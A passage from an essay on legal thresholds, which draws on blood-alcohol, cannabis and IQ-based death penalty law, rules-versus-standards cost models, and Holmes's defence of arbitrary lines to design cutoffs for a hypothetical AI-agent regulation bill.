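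Negligence is no easier to rank. Suppose one careless act risks harm worth $100 for a benefit of $90, and another risks harm worth $50 for a benefit of $10. The first is worse if judges look only at the harm, but the second is worse if they look at how far the harm exceeds the benefit. Sometimes it is unclear even whether moving along a scale makes things better or worse. The philosopher Larry Temkin describes a series of societies, each with a thousand people, in which one person is badly off, then two, and so on until only one is well off. He finds plausible arguments that inequality gets steadily worse along the series, that it gets steadily better, that it gets worse and then better, and that it stays the same.

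Katz and Sandroni conclude that this is why courts give yes-or-no answers. It makes a scale of agency difficult, because there is no agreed way to weigh running time against money. Under a yes-or-no law, a court still has to weigh the same factors when it applies "substantial autonomy" to an agent that runs for a week with no money and a very fast agent with $100,000. But the court has to make fewer comparisons, because it doesn't have to rank the agents on each side of the line.

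The drafters could also set an exchange rate, such as one point per hour and one point per $1,000. Choosing that rate over a slightly different one would be arbitrary, but they could still defend it as reasonable. The objection does not arise if a single quantity is enough for the purpose, as it may be for an hourly inspection charge.

### Whether morality is continuous

Kolber's case for smoothing the law rests partly on the idea that blame increases gradually. Segev (2021) sets out this argument in *Continuity in Morality and Law*. Its premises are that morality is usually continuous and that the law should usually track morality, and it concludes that the law should often be continuous. Segev accepts the first premise, but only by adopting a view of morality that few people share.

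Most people think the difference between a permissible act and a wrong one is important, even when the facts of the two acts differ only slightly. Segev imagines a well-off person for whom giving away $1,000 a month would have the best overall results. Giving $990 would be almost as good, and giving nothing would be very bad. Maximising consequentialists, who believe people must always do whatever has the best consequences, have to say that giving $990 and giving nothing are both wrong. Segev prefers scalar consequentialism, which ranks acts from best to worst and measures how far apart they are, without classifying them as right or wrong.

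Larry Alexander's *Scalar Properties, Binary Judgments* (2008) addresses the same puzzle of how yes-or-no verdicts can depend on properties that come in degrees. According to Segev, Alexander thinks that only deontologists have this problem. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as intentionally harming people, can be wrong even when they would have better consequences than the alternatives. Segev replies that the puzzle is in one way more pressing for maximising consequentialists, because they start with consequences that vary smoothly and still reach a sharp verdict. This seems right, since a deontologist can at least point to apparent differences in kind, such as the one between killing someone and letting someone die.

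Lawlor (2009) sees nothing wrong with deriving right and wrong from degrees of goodness, and argues that critics have not shown that every threshold is arbitrary. Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, holds that rightness and wrongness come in degrees.

A lawmaker can leave this dispute open, because Segev's doubts about the second premise apply either way. Segev treats the law as a means to other ends. In Segev's example, a fixed speed limit punishes some drivers who were safe, given their skill, their car and the weather. A ban on "unjustified risk" would match blame more closely, but drivers and police would often misjudge it, and more people might die. The safe driver's fine and the victim's death are both undeserved suffering, so Segev objects when Kolber describes such choices as conflicts between justice and practicality.

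Which law causes less undeserved suffering depends on facts about accidents and enforcement. Segev thinks that if we don't know those facts, existing law is as likely to be too continuous as not continuous enough. This is a fair objection to any general preference for smooth laws, but a weaker one to Kolber's proposals for particular laws, since he agrees that each change needs careful analysis.

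### Counting everyone above a minimum equally

With many cutoffs, how far someone is above the line makes no difference. John Rawls defended a moral version of this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that people qualify for equal justice if they have at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good. People have these capacities to different degrees, but everyone who meets the minimum qualifies equally. Rawls called meeting the minimum a range property and compared it to being inside a circle, where points near the centre are no more inside than points near the edge.

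Richard Arneson objected to this kind of argument in a 1999 essay, *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* Defining a range property does not show that it is the property that matters. If a capacity for reasoning gives people their moral status, it is unclear why much more of that capacity should not give them a higher status. The objection resembles Kolber's complaint about bumpy laws, in that a tiny difference at the minimum matters while a huge difference above it does not.

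One reply is to look for an all-or-nothing property that all humans share. Lipshitz, in *Binary Properties as the Basis of Equality*, explains that such a property is attractive because everyone who has it has it equally. But sceptics insist on a property that can vary among humans, and in any case this strategy is no use to a lawmaker concerned with agency, which comes in degrees.

A better reply is that a capacity sometimes matters because it qualifies people for something, and having more than the required amount makes no difference. An adult who understands a contract can sign it, and a brilliant lawyer's signature on the same contract is no more binding. Rawls similarly thought that anyone with the minimum capacity qualifies for justice, and that extra skill in applying its principles is a talent like any other. This reply works only if someone can say what the capacity is needed for.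 Arneson can renew the objection wherever more of the capacity would serve that purpose better.

Ian Carter gave a different answer in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), arguing that respecting people as agents includes refusing to examine and grade their abilities once they have reached the minimum. On his view, the reason for ignoring differences above the minimum comes from how people should treat each other, not from the capacity itself. A critic may ask why respect allows anyone to check who has reached the minimum. Even so, the reply is strong for adult humans, because they have good reason to resent an official who ranks their rationality.

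Carter's reply does not carry over to the AI bill, because the bill's duties fall on operators, and a regulator who measures what their software can do is not grading them as people. The idea that differences above a sufficient level don't matter applies only to some duties. One log that lets investigators reconstruct what an agent did is enough, even for an agent with $100 million. But an agent that can spend more can also lose more, so requiring every operator above the cutoff to set aside the same reserve against losses would be open to Arneson's objection.

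### Rules, standards and the number of cases

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is about how much of a law's content to settle in advance. Lawmakers set the content of a rule such as "twenty-four hours" before anyone acts, while officials supply much of the content of a standard such as "substantial autonomy" afterwards, when they apply it to what happened. Kaplow compares the two largely by cost. Rules usually cost more to write because the drafters have to do the research at the start, but standards usually cost more to apply because someone may have to repeat that research in every case.

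Suppose a rule costs $1,000,000 to write and $100 per case to apply, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $1,000 per case to apply. For *n* cases, the rule costs 1,000,000 + 100*n* and the standard costs 100,000 + 1,000*n*. The two costs are equal when 900*n* = 900,000, which is at 1,000 cases.

| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,010,000 | $200,000 |
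| 1,000 | $1,100,000 | $1,100,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,000,000 | $10,100,000 |

The cases include lawsuits and every time a company pays a lawyer to find out whether its agent counts as autonomous, so a law that rarely reaches court may still have thousands of cases. On Kaplow's analysis, rules suit common conduct that takes similar forms, and standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

A rule that goes out of date can end up costing more than the standard. Suppose 300 cases arise each year for four years, or 1,200 in all. If the rule lasts all four years, it costs $1,120,000, less than the standard's $1,300,000. If new technology forces the legislature to rewrite it after two years at the full price, it costs $2,120,000. A standard may also get cheaper as it ages, because later operators can learn what to expect from early court decisions about "substantial autonomy."

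Mistakes also cost money. The rule in this example saves $900 per case, but if it misclassifies one more case in twenty than the standard does, and each mistake costs $20,000, the extra mistakes add an average of $1,000 per case. The standard is then cheaper no matter how many cases there are.

Kaplow also points out that a rule can be complex. A tax formula with ten variables is a rule, and a ban on "excessive" speed is a standard even though speed is its only variable. Drafters can therefore avoid a crude cutoff by writing a more detailed rule whose content is still settled in advance.

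### Matching the form to the duty

These considerations suggest a rough guide:

- A cutoff suits a duty that people either have or lack, especially when there are many similar cases, or when the people who apply the law have little time or might play favourites.
- A sliding scale suits charges, reserves and the frequency of inspections, provided that the risk rises gradually and officials can measure it cheaply.
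- A standard suits cases that are rare, varied or changing quickly, if the officials who apply it are competent and people can get advice before they act. It is a poor basis for severe punishment, because people need to know beforehand what will bring it on them.

Many laws mix these forms. Tiers replace one large jump with several smaller ones. If crossing a single cutoff adds $9,000 worth of work for an operator, three tiers could add $3,000 each. But more operators will be close to a line.

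A rule can combine a cutoff with a sliding scale, so that trivial cases are exempt and the consequence grows above the cutoff. The consequence still jumps at the cutoff unless the scale starts from zero there. For example, some jurisdictions compensate accident victims in proportion to the defendant's share of the fault, but only if that share is more than half. A victim gets 51% of the loss if the defendant was 51% responsible, but nothing if the defendant was 49% responsible.

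Lawmakers can also apply a case-by-case standard only to the middle of the range. The duty could exempt agents that run for less than an hour and always cover those that run for more than a week, with a regulator judging the rest. This limits expensive judgements to the cases that need them, although operators close to either line can still dispute which side they fall on.

The AI bill could use all three forms for different duties. Registration could begin at a cutoff, the inspection charge could follow a sliding scale, and a standard could require the person responsible for stopping an agent to be competent to do so. The cutoff and the scale both need a measurable quantity, and running time alone is not enough.

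## Choosing what to measure: blood alcohol, cannabis and IQ

In choosing a quantity to replace running time or add to it, the bill's drafters can learn from three that lawmakers and courts have already tried. Legislatures use blood alcohol to define drunk driving, and some also limit THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, in drivers' blood. Courts use IQ to help decide who is too intellectually disabled to execute.

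Blood alcohol has worked well, THC has worked badly, and IQ works only if courts treat a score as approximate. Four tests explain most of the difference:

- The quantity should rise with the risk or condition that the law is about, and in much the same way for different people.
- Someone should be able to measure it before the harm happens.
- Its measurement error should be known, so that the law can allow for it.
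- People should find it hard to change the measurement without also changing the risk.

### Blood alcohol and crashes

American law measures blood alcohol in grams per decilitre (100 millilitres) of blood. A limit such as 0.08 is "per se", so prosecutors have to prove the reading but don't have to prove that the person was driving badly.

It is hard to show that a driver's blood alcohol reading tracks danger. Many drivers who crash have been drinking, but men drink, drive and crash more than women, so some of the link could come from who drinks. Researchers deal with this through case-control studies, in which they breath-test drivers who have just crashed, then test other drivers at similar places and times and compare the two groups. If alcohol made no difference, the readings in both groups would be about the same.

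Robert Borkenstein and colleagues ran the best-known early study in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1962–63, comparing 5,985 drivers in crashes with 7,590 others. It became the gold standard, according to *Alcohol and Highway Safety*, a review from the US federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, but it had several faults. The researchers stopped the comparison drivers at the sites of earlier crashes instead of the crashes they were studying, and they did not correct for people who refused the test.

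In the Grand Rapids results, crash risk also dipped at very low readings before it rose, which made it seem that a little alcohol made drivers safer. The dip disappeared when later researchers took drinking habits into account. At the same reading, frequent drinkers crashed less than people who rarely drank, and they presumably made up much of the group with a little alcohol in their blood.

Blomberg and colleagues matched their drivers more carefully in Long Beach, California, and Fort Lauderdale, Florida, between 1997 and 1999. Their report, *Crash Risk of Alcohol Involved Driving*, covers 2,871 crashes. A police officer and a research assistant went to each crash, then returned a week later at the same time of day and stopped two drivers for comparison. More than 12% of the drivers in crashes had fled, and the teams found and tested 17% of those. The drivers they found had much higher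 blood alcohol than those who stayed, so the study would have underestimated the risk from heavy drinking if it had left them out.

*Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Lacey, Kelley-Baker and colleagues, 2016) used a similar design in Virginia Beach, with more than 3,000 drivers in crashes and 6,000 others. The table below compares the two studies. Each figure is the risk of a crash relative to a sober driver's, adjusted for age, sex and, in the earlier study, several other differences. The earlier study's figure at 0.08 comes from NHTSA, and its other figures come from *Cars and delivery vans*, a fact sheet by SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute.

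| Blood alcohol | Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale | Virginia Beach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1.4 | 2.07 |
| 0.08 | 2.69 | 3.93 |
| 0.10 | just over 4 | 5.64 |
| 0.15 | more than 20 | 12.18 |

The studies' risk estimates differ. Blomberg and colleagues corrected theirs for hit-and-run drivers and refusals, which raises the estimated risk at high readings and may explain some of the gap at 0.15.

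Neither study found a break at 0.05, 0.08 or anywhere else. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because both teams fitted smooth curves to their data, which would hide a small jump. The raw counts are also too low to reveal one. In Virginia Beach, only 18 of the drivers in crashes and 23 of the comparison drivers had readings from 0.05 up to 0.08. Laboratory experiments are more convincing. NHTSA cites a 2004 paper by Ogden and Moskowitz, who found no evidence of a threshold for alcohol's effects, since people already performed worse at the lowest levels that researchers could measure.

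The risk rises more steeply for some harms than for others. The Virginia Beach figures cover crashes of all kinds, most of which damaged only property, and put a driver's risk at about 2 to 4 times a sober driver's between 0.05 and 0.08. AAA's *0.05 BAC Per Se* (2026), a briefing from the American motoring organisation, reports that over almost the same range a driver is at least seven times as likely as a sober one to die in a single-vehicle crash. A legislature therefore has a stronger case for a low limit if it wants to prevent deaths than if it wants to prevent property damage.

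The same reading is also more dangerous in some drivers than in others. Researchers who reanalysed the Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale data found that drivers under 21 with readings of 0.08 or more had 37 times their normal crash risk, while older drivers had about 5 times theirs. Blood alcohol is still a usable proxy for young drivers, but they need a lower cutoff, which many American states set between 0.00 and 0.02.

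Because the risk rises continuously, the evidence does not determine a single limit, and countries have chosen different ones. AAAM (2016), an association for automotive medicine, gives 0.02 for Norway and Sweden. In about 2011, EHS Today's *At-Home Safety* gave 0.03 for Japan and 0.05 for Germany, and quoted a researcher who thought that politics and culture, as well as evidence, had shaped the limits. All these limits are locally arbitrary but not wholly arbitrary, because risk rises with blood alcohol and each country has to decide how much risk to accept.

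### What the alcohol limits do

A limit may also change how people behave, and researchers can test this because the risk doesn't jump at the limit. A driver with a reading of 0.079 is about as dangerous as one with 0.081, but only the second is over the limit. If drivers just above the limit later behave differently from those just below it, the punishment is probably the cause.

Hansen (2015) made this comparison in *Punishment and Deterrence*, using Washington State's breath-test records from 1999 to 2007. In the four years after their test, drivers just above 0.08 were up to 2 percentage points less likely than those just below it to face another drunk-driving test, a reduction of 17%. Washington has a second cutoff at 0.15, where the minimum jail term for a first offence rises from 24 to 48 hours and the driver loses their licence for a year instead of 90 days. Drivers just above 0.15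 were a further percentage point less likely to reoffend, a reduction of 9%.

The comparison would be invalid if drivers could choose which side of a cutoff they landed on. Hansen found no sign of this, since readings did not bunch just below either cutoff. Few people know their own blood alcohol to the third decimal place, and food, water and metabolism all affect it. The police machines are much more exact. Police take two breath samples from each driver, and for at least half of drivers the two readings were within 0.004 of each other. Washington uses the lower reading, so any difference between the two favors the driver.

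Hansen's result concerns people the police had already stopped once, and it does not show that 0.08 is the best place for the line. Penalties that began at 0.05 might have a similar effect at that level. Hansen's *Punishment and Deterrence* (2014), an earlier draft, concluded that a limit of 0.05 would save relatively few lives, and that penalties which rose steadily with the reading would do more to deter the most dangerous drivers. Such penalties would be a smooth law in Kolber's sense. The published paper's abstract repeats neither conclusion.

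Studies of places that changed their limits give more support to lower ones. Hansen cites research finding that lowering the limit from 0.10 to 0.08 reduced traffic deaths by up to 7.2%. Utah moved to 0.05 at the end of 2018. In a 2022 evaluation for the federal government, researchers found that Utah's rate of fatal crashes per mile driven fell by 19.8% between 2016 and 2019, compared with 5.6% in the rest of the country. The difference is large, but Utah's fatal crashes fell only from 259 to 225, and a total of that size can easily change by fifteen or twenty from year to year by chance. The law probably helped, but the evaluation leaves a lot of doubt about how much.

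The other 49 states have kept their limit at 0.08, according to The Nation's Health. In June 2026 AAA was urging them all to follow Utah, and it estimated that a nationwide limit of 0.05 would save 1,302 lives a year.

### Why THC limits work badly

When states began to legalise cannabis, an equivalent limit for THC was an obvious goal. Voters in Washington State adopted one in 2012, at 5 nanograms per millilitre of blood.

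THC behaves differently from alcohol in the body. After someone smokes cannabis, the level in the blood peaks within minutes and then falls steeply as the drug moves into fat and other tissue, but the person may stay intoxicated for hours. The THC then returns slowly to the blood, so a daily user can have a measurable amount there days after the effects have worn off. Police also need time to get a blood sample, and much of the THC present during the drive may have left the blood by then. A driver who was badly impaired an hour ago can therefore have a lower reading than a heavy user who is sober.

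In 2016 the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to the motoring organisation, published a study of whether any blood THC limit could reliably identify impaired drivers. Its researchers studied drivers arrested for impaired driving whose blood contained no drug except THC, and compared their THC levels with their performance on roadside tests such as standing on one leg. Drivers above 5 nanograms did about as badly as drivers below it. Every limit the researchers tried would have cleared many drivers who had failed the tests and caught many who had passed, so they concluded that a fixed limit had no scientific support.

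One weakness of this study is that police had arrested these people because they seemed impaired, and it is hard to find a link between impairment and anything else in a group where nearly everyone seems impaired. Experiments avoid this problem. Thomas Marcotte and colleagues reported a trial in 2022 in which 191 regular cannabis users smoked either cannabis or a placebo and then drove in a simulator. Cannabis made their driving worse on average, but the amount of THC in their blood did not predict how badly they drove.

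The crash studies don't provide a basis for a limit either. In Virginia Beach, the odds of a crash were 1.25 times as high for drivers with THC as for drivers without drugs. The figure fell to 1.00 after Lacey and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and alcohol. Most of the difference came from age, since young drivers crash more. Studies of fatal crashes have found more risk. *Interaction of marijuana and alcohol on fatal motor vehicle crash risk* puts the odds at 1.76 times a sober driver's for cannabis alone, and at 58.33 times for alcohol alone at 0.08 or above.

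Even the lower figure does not mean that driving while high is safe. These studies compare drivers with any THC in their system to drivers with none, so they group people who have just smoked with people who smoked long before. For the same reason, they do not show how risk changes with the amount of THC, which a lawmaker would need to know to set a limit. NHTSA (2018) stated in a filing that there was no way to measure how much of a drug a driver had taken or how impaired the driver was.

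States have dealt with this in several ways:

- Washington has a per se limit of 5 nanograms.
- Colorado uses the same number, but there it only allows a jury to infer that the driver was impaired, and the driver can offer evidence against this.
- Some states forbid driving with any THC in the blood. This is easy to apply but very over-inclusive, because it covers people whose last joint was days ago.
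- Most states use a standard. Prosecutors have to prove that the driver was impaired, from the driving itself, what the police officer saw, and sometimes an examination by an officer with special training.

A THC limit doesn't even let people know in advance whether they are over it, as numerical limits usually do. A drinker can count drinks and stay well below the limit, but a cannabis user has no practical way to know whether the level in her blood is 3 nanograms or 7. Because the number also tracks impairment poorly, the states that rely on a standard seem to have made the better choice.

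### IQ and the death penalty

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids executing people with an intellectual disability, but left the states to work out how to identify them. Alabama's highest court responded with a three-part definition, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Defendants must prove that they have an IQ of 70 or below and serious difficulty coping with everyday life, and that these problems appeared before the age of eighteen.

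The IQ cutoff of 70 comes from clinical practice, and it is also locally arbitrary. Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. A score of 70 is therefore two standard deviations below average, and only about 2% of people score lower.

Florida treated an IQ score of 70 as a strict cutoff and refused to hear other evidence of disability from prisoners who scored above it. Freddie Hall, a death row prisoner there, had seven valid scores between 71 and 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court wrote that intellectual disability is "a condition, not a number" and ruled against the state for two connected reasons. Florida treated the score as conclusive, although experts would have considered other evidence, and it relied on the score while ignoring the test's known measurement error.

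The Court went further in *Moore v. Texas* (2017). Bobby Moore had scored 74, which gave a range of 69 to 79 after accounting for the test's margin of error. Because the range reached down to 70, the Texas courts had to consider how he coped with daily life. They had dismissed the lower end of the range, reasoning that he was probably depressed and not trying, but the Supreme Court held that additional sources of error can't narrow the range.

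These rulings replaced a strict line with a zone in which the score cannot settle the case. Like any borderline class, the zone has an edge. With a margin of five points, a score of 75 requires a fuller inquiry, but a score of 76 may not. This edge does less harm than Florida's line because someone who scores 76 is much less likely than someone who scores 71 to have a true IQ of 70 or below.

### When there are five scores

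*Hamm v. Smith* concerned a prisoner with several IQ scores in or near this zone. Joseph Smith, convicted of murder by an Alabama jury, scored 75 and 74 at school and 72 before his sentencing in 1998. Years later he scored 74 on a test given by the state's expert and 78 on one given by his own. A federal trial court called the case close, considered how he had coped with everyday life, and found him intellectually disabled. An appeals court agreed.

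Alabama took the case to the Supreme Court, which heard it on 10 December 2025. Howe, a legal journalist, explained before the hearing that Alabama thought the lower courts had looked too much at individual scores and too little at their combined effect. The state suggested several ways to combine the scores. Smith's average is 74.6, his median is 74 and his highest score is 78, all above 70.

The state also suggested a composite score, which ranks a person's overall results against everyone else's. The composite is further from 100 than the average of the scores, because it is rarer to score about 75 on five tests than on one. Smith's five scores fall short of 100 by a total of 127 points. If each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the total is 15 × √(5 + 20 × 0.9), or about 72 points. Smith is then 127/72, or roughly 1.77, standard deviations below average,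 which corresponds to an IQ of about 73.5. This is still above 70, but in another case the choice of method could decide whether a prisoner can be executed.

Experts disagree about whether to adjust an IQ estimate up or down when a person has several scores. Justice Alito, in dissent, cited studies suggesting that the higher scores are the better guide. An association of disability specialists told the Court that when all the scores are close to the boundary, the true score may be lower still. It appealed to regression to the mean, which is puzzling, because that normally moves the estimate towards 100. The composite calculation is a better argument for a lower estimate.

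On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the case as "improvidently granted", meaning that the Court should not have agreed to hear it. The justices split 5–4 (Dwyer, 2026, *Supreme Court narrowly spares 'intellectually disabled' murderer from execution*). The appeals court's ruling stands, so Alabama cannot execute Smith, but there is still no national rule on how to treat several IQ scores. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* describes the question as unresolved.

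Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the dismissal, pointed out that none of the experts in Smith's case had combined his scores by any of the methods Alabama now proposed. Alito warned that without more guidance, these hearings would become battles between experts, and a prisoner's life would depend on which one the judge believed. This is a serious problem because two judges could reach opposite results from the same five scores.

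A formula would still be a poor choice. Smith's lawyers found only 43 cases since *Hall* in which courts had weighed several IQ scores, and Kaplow's analysis favours standards for rare and varied cases. The need for advance notice usually counts against standards when the punishment is severe, but it matters little here because people don't plan crimes around their IQ scores.

Unlike a blood alcohol reading, an IQ score can be lowered by not trying, and a prisoner has a strong reason to do that. Courts can check for this by looking at older evidence. Smith scored 75 and 74 at school, long before he faced a death sentence, and his later scores are close to those. Alabama's requirement that the problems appeared before age eighteen makes faking harder in the same way.

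### Running time and other quantities for the bill

Some faults in a proxy are easy to work around. If different groups face different risks at the same reading, the law can set a separate cutoff for each, as it does for young drivers. If a measurement has a known error, the law can use the lower of two readings or consider other evidence near the line. Drafters also have to consider the harm such errors cause when they choose the number, which is the next stage. The problem is much worse when the quantity measured barely tracks the risk, as with THC in blood, because even a perfectly accurate test would not fix the limit.

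Running time does well on two of the four tests, because an operator can measure it almost exactly and before anything goes wrong. But it tracks risk poorly when agents differ in what they can spend or change, and it is very easy to manipulate. A driver can lower her blood alcohol reading only by drinking less or waiting, and either makes her safer. An engineer can keep an agent's running time below twenty-four hours by stopping it after twenty-three and restarting it a minute later from its saved notes, which leaves it just as dangerous as before.

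The drafters could close that gap by counting all the time an agent spends on the same task, however often someone restarts it. They could also add a second trigger, such as the amount of money the agent can spend without approval. An operator can measure this in advance too, and it directly limits at least one kind of loss. To get under a spending cutoff, the operator would have to give the agent less money, which reduces what it can lose, unless the operator splits the budget among several agents. The bill would therefore have to apply the cutoff to the combined budget of agents that work together. Training compute, which several existing AI laws rely on, has to pass the same four tests.

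## Choosing where the line goes and justifying the arbitrary part

Suppose the drafters of the AI bill convert an agent's running time across restarts and its combined budget into a single score from 0 to 10, using a published exchange rate. They must still choose the score at which the duty begins. Evidence about harms and costs can rule out most of the scale, but it will leave several neighbouring scores that are about equally good, and the drafters will need a different kind of reason to choose among them.

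### Narrowing the range

In a simple example, 1,000 AI systems are spread evenly over the scale, with 100 to each point. Imposing the duty on a system with score *x* prevents harm worth 2*x* and costs 10 in the same units. For a system that scores 8, the duty prevents harm worth 16, a net gain of 6. For one that scores 3, it prevents harm worth 6, a net loss of 4. The benefit equals the cost at a score of 5, so the duty should cover the 500 systems above that score. The net gain per system ranges from 0 to 10 and averages 5, for a total of 2,500.

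Suppose the drafters put the cutoff too high, at 5 + *d*. They leave out 100*d* systems that they should have covered. The gain they miss on each one ranges from 0 to 2*d* and averages *d*, so the total loss is 100*d*². If they put the cutoff too low by the same amount, they cover 100*d* systems for which the duty costs more than it prevents, and the loss is again 100*d*².

| Cutoff | Systems covered | Net benefit | Loss compared with 5 |
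|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 5.1 | 490 | 2,499 | 1 |
| 6 | 400 | 2,400 | 100 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 900 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |

In general, misplacing the cutoff by *d* points causes a loss of ½ × *f* × *b* × *d*². Here *f* is the number of systems per point near the cutoff, and *b* is how much the net benefit of covering a system rises with each point. In the example, *f* is 100 and *b* is 2. The loss grows with the square of *d* because a bigger mistake misclassifies more systems, including ones for which the classification matters more.

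This gives the drafters an answer to the critic who says that if 5 is acceptable, 5.1 must be too, and then 5.2, and so on. The critic is right that one small move hardly matters, but wrong to conclude that any number of them would be harmless. The first move of 0.1 reduces the benefit by only 1 out of 2,500, but the second reduces it by 3, the third by 5, and the fiftieth by 99. By then the cutoff is at 10, the duty covers nobody, and the whole benefit is gone. Smaller steps don't change the total, since five hundred moves of 0.01 also lose 2,500.

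The example also shows that the lack of a natural boundary is less of a problem than it seems. Suppose there were a sharp break at 5, so that covering any system below it lost 5 and covering any system above it gained 5. Moving the cutoff by 0.1 would then misclassify ten systems and lose 5 on each, for a total loss of 50 instead of 1. The right cutoff is harder to find when risk rises gradually than when there is a sharp break, but a near miss does very little harm.

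Drafters will rarely know the costs exactly. If they think the duty costs between 8 and 12 per system, the best cutoff is between 4 and 6. A cutoff of 5 loses at most 100 wherever the best cutoff falls in that range, whereas a cutoff of 4 loses 400 if the best cutoff is 6. This is a modest reason to choose a cutoff near the middle of the range.

The range also depends on how much the public cares about the harm. A legislature that counted the same harm twice as heavily would put the cutoff at 2.5. Blood alcohol limits probably differ between countries partly for this reason.

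### What a poor measurement costs

So far the regulator has known every score exactly. Suppose instead that each measurement is off by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. If a system's score comes out one point too low, the result is the same as applying a cutoff of 6 to that system. Each error therefore does as much damage as misplacing the cutoff by the same amount, and the average loss is about 100*s*². This figure is approximate because once an error is big enough to run off the end of the scale, making it bigger does no extra harm. When *s* is 2 and the errors follow a bell curve, the loss is about 390 instead of 400.

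With measurement this poor, a cutoff in exactly the right place can therefore lose nearly four times as much as a perfectly measured cutoff that is a whole point off. When a law has both faults, the total loss is roughly 100(*d*² + *s*²). A committee that spends a month debating whether the cutoff should be 5 or 5.5 is arguing about a loss of 25. If it used the month to find a way to cut *s* from 2 to 1, it would reduce the loss by nearly 300.

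The model rests on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful for AI agents:

- It assumes that systems are spread evenly. If 500 of them crowded into the point around the cutoff, a shift of 0.1 would cost 5 instead of 1. Operators may create a crowd themselves by designing agents to score 4.9.
- It assumes that harm rises in a straight line. Over a short stretch almost any smooth curve is close to straight, so the formula is safer for a shift of 0.1 than for a shift of 3. If harm rises much faster at high scores, a cutoff that is far too high costs more than one that is equally far too low, and drafters who are unsure should lean towards a lower number.
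- It assumes that errors are random. An operator who can push a dangerous system's score down produces errors that are worst where they matter most.
- It adds up gains and losses without regard to who bears them.

The drafters would be guessing at most of these numbers, but the exercise is still useful because it shows which guesses matter. It suggests that they should worry about measurement and about putting the line far from where it should be, and stop worrying about the exact figure, though they still have to choose one.

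### Holmes and the 59-month loan

The best-known judicial defence of drawing an arbitrary line is Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman* (1928). The case concerned a Kentucky tax of 20 cents per $100 on recording a mortgage, which applied only if the loan ran for at least five years. A company that borrowed $1 million for 60 months owed $2,000 in tax, but if it borrowed the same sum for 59 months it owed none.

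The majority struck the tax down as arbitrary. It accepted that Kentucky could charge more for longer loans, because legal priority is worth more to a lender the longer it lasts. But it did not accept that one borrower should pay while another, whose loan differed only in length, was entirely exempt.

Holmes, whose opinion three other justices joined, replied that the law has to distinguish night from day and childhood from maturity, so someone has to fix a point between them. The point looks arbitrary to anyone who ignores the need for it, because it could just as well be a little to one side or the other. But when a line is necessary and there is no logical way to fix it precisely, judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". Holmes thought Kentucky could reasonably tax large deals in the money market and spare needy people who had mortgaged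 their houses for short loans. He had some doubt about using five years to separate the two, but he could not call it wrong.

Justice Louis Brandeis added a long list of lines the Court had already upheld. A fire inspection law applied to hotels with 50 rooms but not to hotels with 49. Another law banned herding sheep within two miles of a house but allowed it a yard further out. Under an Illinois inheritance tax, an heir who received $10,000 kept $9,700, while an heir who received $10,001 kept $9,600.96, which is $99.04 less.

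Holmes's argument works only if a line is necessary, which the majority denied. Kentucky could have charged a set amount for each year of the loan. If the state wanted to spare small borrowers, it did need to exempt someone, but the size of the loan looks like a better proxy than its length. So the majority had a reasonable complaint about the form of the tax, and perhaps about what it measured. Neither complaint is about choosing 60 months over 59, and Holmes seems right about that choice. The loss calculation also gives some meaning to "very wide", since a cutoff at 5.1 loses 0.04% of the available benefit and a cutoff at 8 loses 36%.

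### Settling what reasons leave open

Holmes explained why judges should leave a line alone, but the operator who has to obey it may still want to know why she should accept a number that nobody can derive.

Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae* that human law could come from moral principles in two ways. Some laws are conclusions, such as the ban on killing, which follows from the principle that one should harm nobody. Others give a general principle a particular form, which Aquinas called *determinatio*. He compared this to a builder who must give the general idea of a house a definite shape. The principle that wrongdoers should be punished, for example, does not fix the sentence. Aquinas held that laws of this second kind get their force from human law alone.

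The legal philosopher John Finnis revived the idea in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He has used the example of an architect commissioned to design a maternity hospital. The commission rules out many designs, including any with doors too low to walk through, but it does not settle the exact height of the doors. The architect has to pick one, and once she has, the builders have a good reason to use that height and no other.

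In the AI bill, the calculation serves the same purpose as the commission. It rules out 1 and 9 and leaves the legislature to choose among numbers close to 5. The chosen number binds people because the community needs a single answer and the legislature has the authority to give one. If a trade association had picked the same number, nobody outside it would have had to comply. This argument doesn't justify choosing a number outside the range, so a cutoff of 9 would still be a bad one even if the legislature enacted it.

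In *Arbitrariness*, Endicott (2014) distinguishes two senses of the word. In the general sense, a decision is arbitrary if no reasons in its favour distinguish it from an unreasoned choice. In the narrower sense, which is the one that matters for the rule of law, a decision is arbitrary if the law ought to demand some justification beyond the fact that the decision maker made it, and none exists. Choosing 5 over 5.1 is arbitrary in the general sense. But if the legislature has given good reasons for the range, the choice is not arbitrary in the narrower sense, because nobody should expect a further reason for the last digit.

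Endicott also argues that a decision is not arbitrary just because a better one was available. He thinks two court rulings got this wrong. In 2008 the Indian government handed out mobile phone spectrum cheaply to the companies that applied first, to attract investment in rural coverage. In 2012 India's Supreme Court held that this was arbitrary, largely because an auction would have served the public better. Canada's Supreme Court held that the federal government had acted arbitrarily when it withdrew a legal exemption from a Vancouver clinic where people could inject drugs under supervision, since the clinic saved lives. Both courts may have been right about the policy. But if "arbitrary" means "not the best", judges become policymakers, because they have to decide what the best telecoms or health policy would be. India's court qualified its position later that year, when it said that the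 constitution did not require auctions.

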